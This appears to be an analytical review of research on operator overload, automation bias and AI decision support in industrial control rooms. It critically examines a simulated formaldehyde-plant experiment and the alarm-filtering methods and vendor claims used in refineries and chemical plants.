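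Overloaded operators might defer to an AI's diagnosis because they do not have the attention to check it. Or they might never read it, because it is one more message on a crowded screen. If they defer, they will check the aid least when its mistakes matter most. If they do not read the diagnosis, it will have little effect during an alarm flood, whether it is right or wrong.

In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) write about sailors who monitor a submarine's computer network. They argue that chronic overload makes an operator either abandon the display or accept whatever it shows without checking. They offer no data of their own and do not predict which operators will do which. They cite figures from the company Vectra AI that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and cannot act on 67% of them. But the teams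 also report that 83% of the alerts are false, so they may be ignoring alerts because they are busy or because the alerts are poor.

"Load" is also ambiguous, since it can mean more tasks at once, less time for each decision, or advice that takes more work to check. Operators usually face all three during an upset, but most experiments change only one.

### Several tasks at once

During an upset, a board operator may be controlling a furnace by hand and answering the radio while an automatic system monitors the fuel gas drum. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) set up a similar division of labour in a simulated flight on a personal computer. Across two experiments, 40 people each completed four 30-minute sessions. In the version with several tasks, participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by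 hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 adult participants. The automated routine monitored four temperature and pressure meters, and 16 malfunctions occurred every 10 minutes. The routine normally detected and corrected them. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted.

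For half of the participants, the routine's reliability never changed. It caught either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56%) of the 16 malfunctions in every 10 minutes. For the other half, its reliability alternated between those two levels every 10 minutes.

After the first 40 minutes, people with the alternating routine were catching more than 80% of what it missed, while the detection rate stayed low for people with the unchanging routine. In the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the routine off, and the people who had used the unchanging version improved but did not catch up with the other group. When Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the only task, detection was very efficient and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

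Having other tasks mattered, but it was not enough by itself to make people neglect the automation. People with the alternating routine had the same joystick and fuel tanks, and they kept watching the meters. Trust does not explain the neglect very well either, because people whose routine always missed seven of 16 malfunctions did about as badly as those whose routine missed two. The researchers' explanation is that if a system never changes, people form a view of it early on and then stop revising it.

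The instructions probably contributed too. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also to supervise the routine because it was not completely reliable. Some of the "complacency" was therefore probably people following instructions. The result is still relevant to plants, because a plant that installs an aid to watch a drum gives its operators much the same message.

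The routine in this experiment failed without warning, so the result concerns reliance (trusting an aid's silence) and not compliance (acting on its alerts). Extra work seems to reduce compliance, since the students in the simulated chemical plant ignored more alarms once they had an additional task. A busy person may therefore rely more on an aid but comply less with its alerts.

That chemical plant simulation also comes closest to testing the effect of extra tasks in process control. The AutoCAMS students who followed wrong diagnoses all had the same two side tasks, so their results cannot show the effect of changing the number of tasks. Experiments on a simulated formaldehyde plant mostly address the reverse question of how an aid affects workload.

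### Advice that takes work to check

Some advice is easy to check. If an aid reports that one level gauge on the drum has failed, the operator can look at the other gauge. But if it reports that the liquid is coming from a tower in another unit, the operator has to compare flows across several displays and perhaps send someone to look. An upset makes this kind of check harder, because readings all over the plant are abnormal and many fit more than one explanation.

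Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), tied complacency to having several tasks that compete for attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, disagreed about automation bias, which they found in people who had only one task, typically when that task was diagnosis and the aid's answer was complex to verify. They thought the bias depended on the total mental effort a decision demands, whether that comes from other work or from checking the aid's answer. They also warned that the research was fragmented, and that few studies had reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with working without an aid.

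The two then tested the idea with colleagues in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017). They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe medicines for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. The aid warned about this medicine when it was correct, and raised a false alert about a safe one instead when it was wrong. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them in a built-in drug reference.

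A simple case had three medicines and six pieces of information about the patient and the prescriptions, and a complex one had eight medicines and 17 pieces. The third set were simple cases in which a dose calculation interrupted the student.

| Type of case | Missed the dangerous medicine with no aid | Missed it when a wrong aid was silent | Dropped a safe medicine after a false alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
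| Simple | 46% | 79% | 69% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 55% | 79% | 59% |
| Complex | 48% | 75% | 64% |

Wrong advice from the aid did a great deal of harm, but neither complexity nor interruptions significantly changed the amount of harm. On its face, this is evidence against the idea that cognitive load drives automation bias.

However, the experiment may not have varied load much. Without an aid, students missed the dangerous medicine about as often in simple cases as in complex ones, so the complex cases were apparently not much harder. The alert also named the supposed problem and linked to the right page of the drug reference, so a false alert took about as much work to check on a long list as on a short one. The interruption appeared only while a student was reading drug information, and Lyell and colleagues left out cases in which it never appeared. Their figures for interrupted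 cases therefore cover only students who had started to look something up.

Other experiments suggest that the effort of checking does matter, because some AutoCAMS students and the people labelling data both took shortcuts when the work was harder. AutoCAMS is a process task, so there is at least some evidence that this kind of load matters in process work. But most of its faults took only a few readings to verify, and an operator checking an assistant's account of an unfamiliar upset could face a much longer search.

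### Less time to decide

Control room operators can be short of time. For example, a drum may be three minutes from overflowing when the aid recommends closing a valve.

In two experiments, Tobias Rieger, Manzey and colleagues had people search X-ray images of luggage for either 9 or 4.5 seconds. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with a less reliable one. The shorter time hurt performance with or without an aid when the advice came before people inspected the image, but hurt only the people without an aid when the advice came afterward.

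Neither result looks like strong deference. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so simply accepting its advice under time pressure should have improved their performance, but performance never improved. However, accuracy scores cannot show how much people relied on the aid, since they may have followed it more often in some cases and less often in others.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured reliance more directly, and with professionals. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated it again for the same images, with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

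Reliance scores ranged from 0, for experts who did not move towards the AI's estimate, to 1, for those who adopted it completely. If an expert first estimated 20%, the AI's estimate was 40% and the expert then changed to 30%, the score was 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

The experts made no more outright errors with the countdown than without it. Rosbach and colleagues counted an error as automation bias when an expert first placed a sample on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold used for DNA sequencing, and then moved to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. Some of these errors may not be due to the AI, because an expert who repeats an estimate two weeks later can cross the threshold anyway,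 and nobody repeated the task without AI.

The errors averaged 27.8 percentage points from the true value under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they did not test the difference statistically. With 19 cases in each group and very wide variation within both, the difference could easily be due to chance.

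Leaning harder on the AI may also have been sensible. Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. If a person's own judgement gets worse under pressure and the AI's does not, the AI's answer deserves more weight. Relying on it more is over-trust only if people give its answer more weight than it deserves, or if they could have seen that the answer was wrong.

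The luggage and pathology experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. Screeners had to answer yes or no, so a slight pull towards the aid often didn't change their answer. The pathologists estimated percentages, and the reliance score could register a shift of only a few points towards the AI. The timing of the advice also differed. It helped hurried screeners only when they had already looked at the image themselves, whereas the pathologists saw the AI's estimates two weeks after making their own.

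Experience mattered more than the countdown. Reliance scores were about 0.06 lower with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15), and the difference for a single step was the same size as the countdown's effect. This is mildly encouraging for trained crews, but only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, and years in the job may reflect other differences between people.

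None of this evidence comes from people running a process. The AutoCAMS experiment by Lorenz and others did include a deadline for objecting, but only with one kind of aid, so it did not isolate the effect of time pressure. A plant, unlike a suitcase, also keeps changing while the operator thinks.

### When nothing happens for hours

Operators spend much of their working time with too little to do, and their attention lapses then as well. Gouraud and colleagues report that people's minds wander between 24% and 60% of the time, depending on the study, and more often during tasks that are easy, long, familiar or monotonous, such as a night shift at a steady plant. They also cite an analysis of NASA's aviation incident reports by Mosier and others, which found that a lapse in vigilance was a probable factor in 77% of the incidents where over-reliance on automation was suspected.

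People in the flight simulation monitored the automation very well when they had nothing else to do, but their sessions were nothing like a quiet shift. Each session lasted half an hour, with several malfunctions to catch every 10 minutes. Gouraud and colleagues cite other work in which people were worse at detecting signals when the signals were rarer. A good aid in a plant might make one serious mistake a year, and a 30-minute experiment is very weak evidence of whether a bored operator would catch it.

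Quiet hours can also make the next upset harder to handle. Gouraud and colleagues describe a theory that people whose minds wander take in less of what is happening and so understand it less well, which in turn makes the task less able to hold their attention. An operator in that state starts an upset with an outdated picture of the plant, just as the number of tasks jumps. Some evidence from air traffic control fits this. As traffic increased, controllers who only watched it answered questions about it more slowly and remembered less of it.

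Most of this research concerns pilots, controllers and drivers. One of the few findings from power plants suggests disuse of automation. Operators told a researcher that they generally avoided its higher levels because they "don't know what it is doing".

### Deference or disuse?

The evidence suggests that overloaded operators tend to defer to an aid when it is silent or its advice is easy to accept, and to disregard it when an alert requires extra work. A plausible reason is that overloaded people do whatever takes the least effort. If a drum monitor is silent, the easiest response is to leave the drum alone. If it sounds an alarm that someone has to investigate, the easiest response is to acknowledge the alarm and carry on. If an aid names a tower and offers a button that closes the valve, pressing the button may take less effort than checking the advice or ignoring it.

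There is fairly strong evidence, at least from the laboratory, that people monitor silent automation less when they have other tasks. The evidence that load makes them follow more wrong advice is weak, because the prescribing experiment found no effect of complexity or interruptions, and the countdown did not increase the number of pathologists' errors. But the students in the prescribing experiment followed most of the false alerts even in simple cases, so operators may not need to be overloaded to follow bad advice.

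Overload and over-trust are therefore partly the same problem. Fewer alarms should give operators more time to watch for what the automation misses, but may do little to make them question a diagnosis stated with confidence. Removing so much work that a shift becomes monotonous could also make operators less attentive.

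## Whether AI advice lowers workload at the cost of understanding

An aid that diagnoses faults can save an overloaded board operator a lot of work, but it may also reduce the operator's understanding of the plant. Researchers from Turin, Dublin and elsewhere tested this on a simulated formaldehyde plant, using an AI adviser they had built. Their several papers on the experiment contradict each other about operators' understanding and make claims about workload that go beyond the data.

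### Three faults and four kinds of support

The simulated plant makes about 10,000 kilograms of formaldehyde solution an hour by partly oxidising methanol with air. It has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant nuisance alarms. Participants worked with three screens: an overview of the plant, a detailed display of one of its six sections, and a support panel with the alarm list and a production graph.

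In the first fault, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen normally fills the space left as a pump draws methanol out. When the nitrogen stops, the pressure drops, and the tank can suck in air or implode. The participant has to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow. In the second fault, the main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and turn down the pump in the meantime to slow the pressure drop.

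The third fault, a failure of the cooling water for a heat exchanger, sets off an alarm flood. Nobody can repair it from the control room, so the participant calls a supervisor, who sends an outside operator. The participant then has to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, when the repair is due to be finished.

Ninety-two people each faced all three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. According to Amazu and colleagues, who published the data, most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23. The first group had unprioritised alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms and paper procedures. The third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the same plus advice from the AI.

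### How the AI arrives at its advice

The main part of the AI that Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe is an influence diagram, which builds on a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a map of how variables affect one another, with probabilities attached to the links. An influence diagram adds the actions a person could take and how bad each possible outcome would be. The designers worked out many of the probabilities from the physics of the plant, such as the gas law that governs pressure in the tank, and did not train the diagram on past accidents.

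The AI first checks whether the readings fit together. For readings e₁, e₂ and so on, it calculates

conflict = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … ÷ P(e₁, e₂, …)]

The top line is how often the readings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the bottom line is the model's estimate of how often they occur together. A result above zero means the combination is suspiciously rare.

Suppose the nitrogen valve is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the flow is low 10% of the time, usually because somebody has set it low by hand. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 9% of the time. If the probability of both in the model is only 1%, the conflict is log(0.09 ÷ 0.01), or about 2.2. The AI then searches for a fault that would explain the readings. Suppose a control valve failure has a probability of 2%, and the failure, automatic mode and low flow occur together 0.9% of the time. Including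 the failure changes the conflict to log(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.02 ÷ 0.009), or about −1.6. The readings no longer conflict, so the AI reports a control valve failure.

To choose an action, the AI then multiplies the cost of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities and adds up the results. The designers put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million, so a 2% chance of one would count as a $20,000 loss. The AI makes this calculation for the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and recommends the actions with the lowest expected cost.

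The influence diagram works with ranges, so it can recommend a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour but not an exact figure. A second program, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), supplies the exact figure, such as 5.6. How this program reaches its figure is hard to inspect, so the AI shows the figure only if it falls within the diagram's range. Otherwise the participant sees only the range.

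*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes AI advice that appears in a box in the corner of the support panel. The box can show the cause of a fault before any alarm sounds, and it lists the steps to take. Participants who want to follow the steps click a button to acknowledge the advice. The button blinks whenever the advice changes.

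A conventional procedure takes the operator through troubleshooting, action and monitoring, while the AI's version contains only the actions needed at that moment. The AI handles the first three of the four stages of automation by gathering information, analysing it and choosing an action, so the participant only has to carry it out. This saves time but removes the steps in which a person would normally work out what is wrong.

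### What each kind of support changed

In 2025, Amazu and colleagues compared each group with the next, using data from 87 of the 92 participants. Prioritising the alarms made little difference in the first two faults, but in the flood, significantly fewer people with prioritised alarms than without them let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034).

Prioritised alarms may have had no drawback here, although the group that used them had longer response times and was reported as less accurate. For the third fault, "response time" means how long a participant kept the temperature under control, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds, so a longer time is better. The accuracy result is hard to interpret. Amazu and colleagues define accuracy as the squared difference between a participant's setting and the one in the procedure, so a higher number is worse, yet they describe the group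 with unprioritised alarms as having "higher accuracy".

Moving the procedures from paper to the screen changed very little. People responded faster to the first fault and acknowledged fewer alarms during the flood of alarms. In the second fault, fewer people did either badly or very well.

Adding the AI had a much larger effect, at least in the first two faults. The averages below come from the 2024 report by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, which compared 21 people who had on-screen procedures with 21 who also had the AI.

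| Fault | Measure | Without AI | With AI | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure control | Time to switch to manual | 276 s | 107 s | Yes |
| Pressure control | Time to set the right flow | 339 s | 259 s | No |
| Nitrogen supply | Time to switch to manual | 267 s | 63 s | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply | Time to switch to the backup | 361 s | 155 s | Yes |
| Cooling, with alarm flood | Time to switch to manual | 190 s | 117 s | No |
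| Cooling, with alarm flood | "Response time" | 788 s | 680 s | No |

People with the AI also saw fewer alarms in the first two faults, probably because they often acted before the pressure had fallen far enough to trigger one. They were faster partly because the AI could warn them before the other group got an alarm. An early warning without advice might have achieved some of the same gain.

The AI did not significantly reduce the number of people who failed. In the first fault, nearly everyone succeeded with or without it, so there was almost no room for improvement. In the flood, the only significant difference was that people with the AI acknowledged more alarms.

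The response times in the last row of the table could even count against the AI. By the definition in the 2025 paper, a response time of 680 seconds rather than 788 means that people with the AI lost control of the temperature almost two minutes sooner. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe response time simply as the time it takes to act, which makes the shorter time look like an improvement. The difference was not significant, so it does not show that the AI did harm, but it also does not support the claim that the AI improved performance in the flood.

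### Did paper beat the AI in the flood?

Amazu and colleagues also estimated each group's chance of success with a Bayesian network, separate from the one in the AI, and with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The two models ranked the groups very differently for the alarm flood.

| Support | Success in the flood, Bayesian network | Success in the flood, logistic regression |
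| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprioritised alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| On-screen procedures and AI advice | 31% | 45% |

Amazu and colleagues use the first model to conclude that paper procedures with prioritised alarms worked best in the hardest conditions. They suggest that paper may have helped because it is simple and familiar.

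The two analyses probably disagree because the regression has only one coefficient for the type of support, so it apparently treats the groups as a scale from 1 to 4. With other variables held constant, each step up that scale must then change the odds of success in the same direction. Such a model could hardly have ranked the second group highest, whatever the data. The Bayesian network can estimate each group separately, which makes it the better guide, but its estimates rest on only 21 to 23 people per group.

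The direct comparisons are also inconclusive. In the flood, errors did not differ significantly between paper and on-screen procedures (p = 0.555) or between on-screen procedures and the AI (p = 0.176). Amazu and colleagues did not report a direct test of paper against the AI. With 21 people in each group, the study had a good chance of finding a significant effect only if the AI raised the success rate by roughly 40 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a real benefit or a real harm.

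The number of tests is a further reason for caution. The three comparisons between neighbouring groups involved 96 tests, and about five would be significant by chance if no support had any effect. There were 25 significant results, 15 of them for the AI. Chance cannot plausibly explain why people with the AI reacted so much faster, because those p-values were below 0.001. The few effects of on-screen procedures could be due to chance, and possibly so could the smaller number of errors with prioritised alarms.

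### Did the AI reduce workload?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the AI noticeably reduced workload, but their questionnaire results only weakly support this. They compared 23 people without the AI and 25 with it. The overall NASA-TLX score did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did the scores for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance or effort. Only frustration was significantly lower with the AI. If the AI had no effect and the six scales were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would still be about one in four.

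They also pointed to a lower heart rate in the group with the AI. This result was borderline (p = 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another) and did not account for the participants' ordinary heart rates. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, corrected for this by comparing 41 participants' readings with their own baselines. Heart rate then did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did skin temperature or skin conductance, which rises with sweating.

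During the critical alarms, participants' pupils averaged about 3.3 millimetres with the AI and between 3.5 and 3.6 without it (p = 0.003). Pupils tend to widen when people think hard, so this is the best evidence that the AI made the task less demanding. The p-value is probably too small, though, because the analysis appears to treat about 91 readings from 41 people as if each came from a different person. Pupils also react to light, so the groups could differ slightly just because they looked at different parts of the screens.

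The abstract of the 2025 paper says that the AI reduced mental load particularly in complex scenarios. The data do not show a larger effect in those scenarios, because the difference in pupil size was about the same for all three faults. If the AI did ease the load in the flood, participants still did not control the reactor measurably better.

### Did people understand less?

The evidence on understanding comes from the same 48 people and is even harder to interpret. People with the AI scored significantly lower overall on the SPAM questions, which the experimenters asked during each fault. They also scored lower on the questions about monitoring and intervention, but not on those about planning. SART, in which people rate their own awareness, showed no significant difference.

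Mietkiewicz and colleagues think that people relied too much on the AI, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but understood the situation better. Abbas and colleagues, however, report that the AI increased situation awareness. In what appears to be the same experiment, they compared 47 people with and without the AI and averaged each person's results over the three faults. The same project has therefore produced opposite claims about situation awareness, and Abbas, Amazu and Mietkiewicz co-wrote both papers.

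A more basic problem with the SPAM result is that, according to Amazu and colleagues, the experimenters questioned most groups at set times, mainly in the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, but questioned people with the AI right after specific actions. In the first two faults, people with the AI typically took their first action within three minutes of the start, so some of them may have answered questions several minutes earlier than the others, with less time to look around the plant. They may also have been busy with the action they had just taken. Either could have lowered their scores even if they did not over-rely on the AI.

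People with the AI opened about as many plant displays as people with only on-screen procedures, so the control system's logs don't indicate a large loss of attention. But they opened fewer procedures during the first fault, which suggests they used the AI's advice instead of searching for themselves. This could also be a sensible way to save time, though, because the AI had already given them a shorter version of the same steps.

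The experiment does not establish that AI advice reduced understanding, because the timing of the questions differed between the groups and the other measure of awareness showed no effect. Some loss of understanding is still plausible, and it would fit the claim that more automation makes people less aware of the situation.

Earlier tests of similar aids often did not measure situation awareness. Abbas and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 graduate students used an aid that helped them identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. The aid cut both errors and decision time by 25%, and the students reported less mental workload. Mietkiewicz and colleagues note that neither this experiment nor a 2022 study of an aid for nuclear emergencies measured situation awareness. The benefits found in these studies therefore do not show that users still understood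 the plant.

### The AI never gave wrong advice on purpose

The experiment apparently had no condition with deliberately bad AI advice, so it cannot show how often people would have made commission errors. Participants would have done well whether they understood the fault or just followed the AI's advice.

The AI's first answer does not always resolve the fault, though. In the second fault, it first diagnoses a bad control valve, because the early readings fit either a bad valve or a failed nitrogen supply. About ten seconds later it checks again, finds that the problem persists and changes its diagnosis to the supply. In the third fault, it first recommends a manual adjustment, which is also the first step in the written response. When the adjustment fails, it tells the participant to call the supervisor. Both mistakes are reasonable and the AI soon corrects them itself, so they provide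 little evidence of what people would do if the AI stayed wrong.

The AI also had an easier task than it would have in a real plant. The designers found it infeasible to model the whole process for the third fault, so they built a smaller model for that situation alone. The experiment therefore tested the AI only on faults it had been built to handle. Faced with an unfamiliar fault, it could choose the nearest match among those it was built for, and a student who had seen it succeed three times would have little reason to expect this.

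The students also used the AI for less than an hour in total, whereas operators would use it for years.

### Predicting who will fail

Amazu and colleagues also examined whether a control room's own logs could be used to identify when an operator was likely to have difficulty. They gave their two models the number of alarms, the number of alarms the participant acknowledged, the number of displays the participant opened, and the reaction and response times. The models also received the type of fault and the type of support.

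The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of cases correctly and the logistic regression 86%, but predicting success every time would have been right in about 72% of cases. The Bayesian network missed 22% of the failures, and about 16% of its warnings were false. That record is much better than the pump detector's, described earlier, but failures were also far more common here than they would be in a real control room.

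The number of alarms was the most useful measure for predicting success, followed by the type of fault. Reaction time did not help the models, so operators who switched to manual control sooner were not noticeably more likely to succeed. This weakens the case for the AI, because its clearest benefit was a faster first reaction.

In the regression, opening more displays was associated with fewer failures. Amazu and colleagues had suggested that opening many displays could be a sign of poor awareness, since each task needed only one. The result suggests instead that checking more of the plant helps, or at least that people who do so tend to be better at the job.

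When the researchers added the questionnaires, SART and NASA-TLX scores helped to predict failure, but scores on SPAM, the awareness measure on which people with the AI scored lower, did not. SART has its own weakness, because people filled it in after each fault, when many already knew how it had gone. Those who had just let a reactor overheat were unlikely to report that they understood the situation well.

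The predictions from the logs have a similar problem. The models used totals for the whole session, and a reactor that overheats sets off more alarms. In the flood, failure was defined by an alarm, and response time measured how long the participant had kept control. The predictions were therefore partly based on the effects of failures that had already happened. They also relied on information about which fault the participant faced, which an operator in a real upset may still be trying to find out. A useful warning system would have to work without that information, using only the first few minutes of data.

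Abbas and colleagues propose acting on such predictions. In their design, a hidden Markov model tracks the process and the operator's actions, and estimates whether the operator will be able to handle the situation. If not, the system can ask the operator to approve automating part of the response. This would help the operators who need it most, but they would have to judge the request while already struggling to follow the plant.

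## Whether filtering and predicting alarms solves overload safely

The AI on the simulated formaldehyde plant gave advice beside the alarm list. Other designs shorten the list by removing alarms, hiding them, grouping them or helping operators prevent them. These range from changing one alarm's settings to using software that recognises a whole upset. A shorter list reduces overload directly, but the operator then has to trust whatever selects the alarms.

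### Removing, delaying and shelving alarms

The simplest method is to delete alarms that need no action. Engineers ask, for each alarm, what the operator should do about it and how soon. If nobody can name an action, they can log the signal instead. The review has to cover start-ups and upsets as well as normal running, because an alarm that is usually useless may be the only warning when something goes wrong.

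Deadbands and delays reduce repeating alarms. Suppose a tank has a high-level alarm at 80%, and ripples make the reading swing between 79% and 81%. The alarm then returns every few seconds. With a deadband of five points, it comes on at 80% and clears only when the level falls to 75%, so the operator gets one alarm. With a delay, the alarm sounds only if the level stays above 80% for a set time, such as 30 seconds. These settings suit repeating alarms like those at Toledo.

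Both settings have drawbacks. If the tank fills by one percentage point every 10 seconds, a 30-second delay means the alarm sounds at 83% instead of 80%. The delay also hides every disturbance that lasts less than 30 seconds.

With shelving, the operator chooses which alarms to hide, and a choice that is right at first can be wrong an hour later, as with the two tower alarms at Toledo.

*Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a plant that combines these methods to manage the supply of liquid argon to a particle detector. Its alarms have deadbands, delays and shelving, and are classed as critical or non-critical. A critical alarm notifies the person on duty at any hour, while the notification for a non-critical alarm waits for business hours. If engineers class a critical alarm as non-critical, a problem that starts on a Friday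 evening could wait until Monday.

### One pump trip, with and without suppression

Suppose a pump moves liquid from a tank to a distillation tower, with a spare pump beside it. When the running pump stops, its motor current, outlet pressure and flow all fall past their alarm limits. The operator learns nothing from those three alarms, because a stopped pump always produces them. State-based suppression hides alarms that are normal for the current state of the equipment. Here, it could hide all three whenever that pump has stopped.

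| Alarm after the pump stops | Without suppression | With suppression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pump stopped | Shown | Shown |
| Low motor current | Shown | Hidden |
| Low outlet pressure | Shown | Hidden |
| Low flow to the tower | Shown | Hidden |
| High level in the tank | Shown | Shown |
| Low level in the tower | Shown | Shown |

The list falls from six alarms to three, and the three that remain are enough to tell the operator to start the spare pump.

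Suppose the operator starts the spare, but someone has left its outlet valve closed, so the pump runs without moving any liquid. A low-flow alarm would reveal this, but the rule still hides it because the first pump is stopped. The high-level alarm on the tank is already active, so it will not sound again. An operator who takes the lack of a low-flow alarm to mean that liquid is flowing makes an omission error. Engineers can avoid this by ending the suppression as soon as either pump runs, but only if they anticipate the closed valve.

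A related method shows the first alarm in a chain and hides the ones that normally follow. If a blocked inlet starves the pump, the flow drops first and a protective trip then stops the pump. This method shows the operator the low-flow alarm, while the state-based rule hides that alarm and leaves "pump stopped", which could lead the operator to start a spare pump that draws from the same blocked inlet.

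### Matching floods, finding causes and predicting alarms

Suppression rules work only for upsets that somebody foresaw. In flood matching, engineers instead store past floods with their causes, and software compares each new flood with them. One simple score divides the number of alarms that two floods share by the number of different alarms in the two together. If six alarms have arrived and five of them also appeared in a past flood of eight, the score is 5/9, or 56%. If another past flood of eight shares only two, the score is 2/12, or 17%. The software then shows the cause of the closer match, and perhaps what the crew did about it. At Toledo, flood matching might have pointed the crew to the 2019 incident.

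More elaborate scores also account for order and timing. *A Selective Temporal Hamming distance to find patterns in state transition event* (2025) proposes a distance for large-scale comparison of event records, and cites 2019 work on classifying alarm floods still under way. Early classification matters because a match that comes after the upset cannot help the crew, but the first few alarms often fit several causes. The software will also always find a closest past flood, even when the fault is new to the plant, so it needs a minimum score below which it reports no match.

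Root-cause methods are meant to identify which alarm led to the others, using the layout of the plant or patterns in its records. *LMT* (2026) looks for such patterns in the text of alarm messages. Its case study used 97 alarms from one week on machines that handle computer chips for testing. Those machines often stop after an alarm until someone has fixed the problem, which keeps the chains of alarms short. A refinery keeps running after an alarm, and on the day of the Toledo fire, alarms arrived at an average rate of about 97 every 20 minutes, many of them from unrelated parts of the plant.

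Prediction is meant to warn the operator before any alarm sounds. If the operator then prevents the upset, none of its alarms sound. The AI on the formaldehyde plant probably prevented some of the students' alarms this way. A missed prediction does less harm than a wrongly hidden alarm, because the ordinary alarm still sounds. But a false prediction adds a message to the list, and operators who get used to early warnings may watch the trends less closely.

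### What a 95% reliable filter loses

Suppose an alarm flood contains four alarms that need action, and a filter keeps each with probability 0.95. If its errors are independent, it keeps all four with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. So in about 19% of such floods, the filter removes at least one alarm the operator needed. The table repeats the calculation for other filters and for a plant with 12 such floods a year.

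| Chance of keeping each needed alarm | Floods that lose at least one of four | Such floods in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 34% | 4.1 |
| 95% | 19% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.05 |

In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that misclassifies an upset could hide all four alarms together. In the extreme case, a 95% filter would hide all four in 5% of floods and none in the rest. The average loss would still be 0.2 alarms per flood, but when all four are hidden, the operator has none left to suggest that something is missing.

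A filter that loses alarms can still be much better than no filter, because overloaded operators miss alarms too. In an invented example, an operator acts on 60% of the needed alarms in an unfiltered alarm flood, and on 90% of those that remain after filtering. With the 95% filter, the operator then acts on about 86% of all needed alarms (0.95 × 0.90), and the chance of dealing with all four rises from 13% to 53%. If the operator would have acted on 90% of the needed alarms without the filter, adding it makes the response worse. Judging a filter therefore requires knowing how well operators respond both with and without it.

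How much harm an error does also depends on whether the filter deletes alarms or moves them to a second list, where an operator with a spare minute can still look for them. Plants can also exempt their most critical alarms from filtering, though this makes the list longer during a severe upset.

### What plants report

Vendors report the largest recent reductions in alarms. Emerson (2026), which makes control systems, describes the Petromidia refinery in Romania, where operators routinely faced alarm floods and some alarms stayed on permanently in normal operation. Engineers used Emerson's software to find the alarms that sounded most often or never cleared, and checked proposed changes to limits, priorities and suppression against plant data. Emerson says alarms in normal operation fell from more than two million a month to fewer than 50,000.

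Over a 30-day month, that is a drop from about 463 alarms every 10 minutes to about 12 across the whole site. Emerson says alarm rates are now within EEMUA's guideline of one alarm per operator every 10 minutes. About 12 operators sharing the alarms equally would meet that guideline, but Emerson does not give the number of operators. A monthly average from normal operation also cannot show the alarm rate during an upset.

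In a video from Emerson, Brian Gustin, an engineer at another customer, the chemical company Covestro in Baytown, Texas, says the site cut its floods from more than 130 alarms to the 30s. Time in flood fell from 10% of each month to 1%, roughly the level that ISA-18.2 recommends. Measuring floods is more useful than reporting a monthly total, although 30-odd alarms within 10 minutes would still be hard for one operator to handle.

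Most of this improvement probably came from fixing badly configured alarms, which needs no machine learning and carries fairly little risk. Deleting an alarm that has been on for a year removes almost no useful information. But neither account reports whether engineers removed or suppressed any alarm that operators later needed, or whether operators handled process upsets better afterwards.

### Accurate software and the people who use it

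Research on newer methods mostly measures the software's performance, which can differ sharply between a simulator and a plant. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested how well 11 detectors caught disturbances that imitated deliberate attacks, using a simulated chemical process and data from a real facility that circulates hot liquid sodium. Blakely compared the detectors at the same false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On the simulator, the older statistical methods caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances. On the real facility's data, detection rates fell unevenly, and neural networks did worst.

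Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% may be too high. At that rate, a detector that checks the plant once a minute gives about 10 false alarms a week, and a plant might run dozens of detectors.

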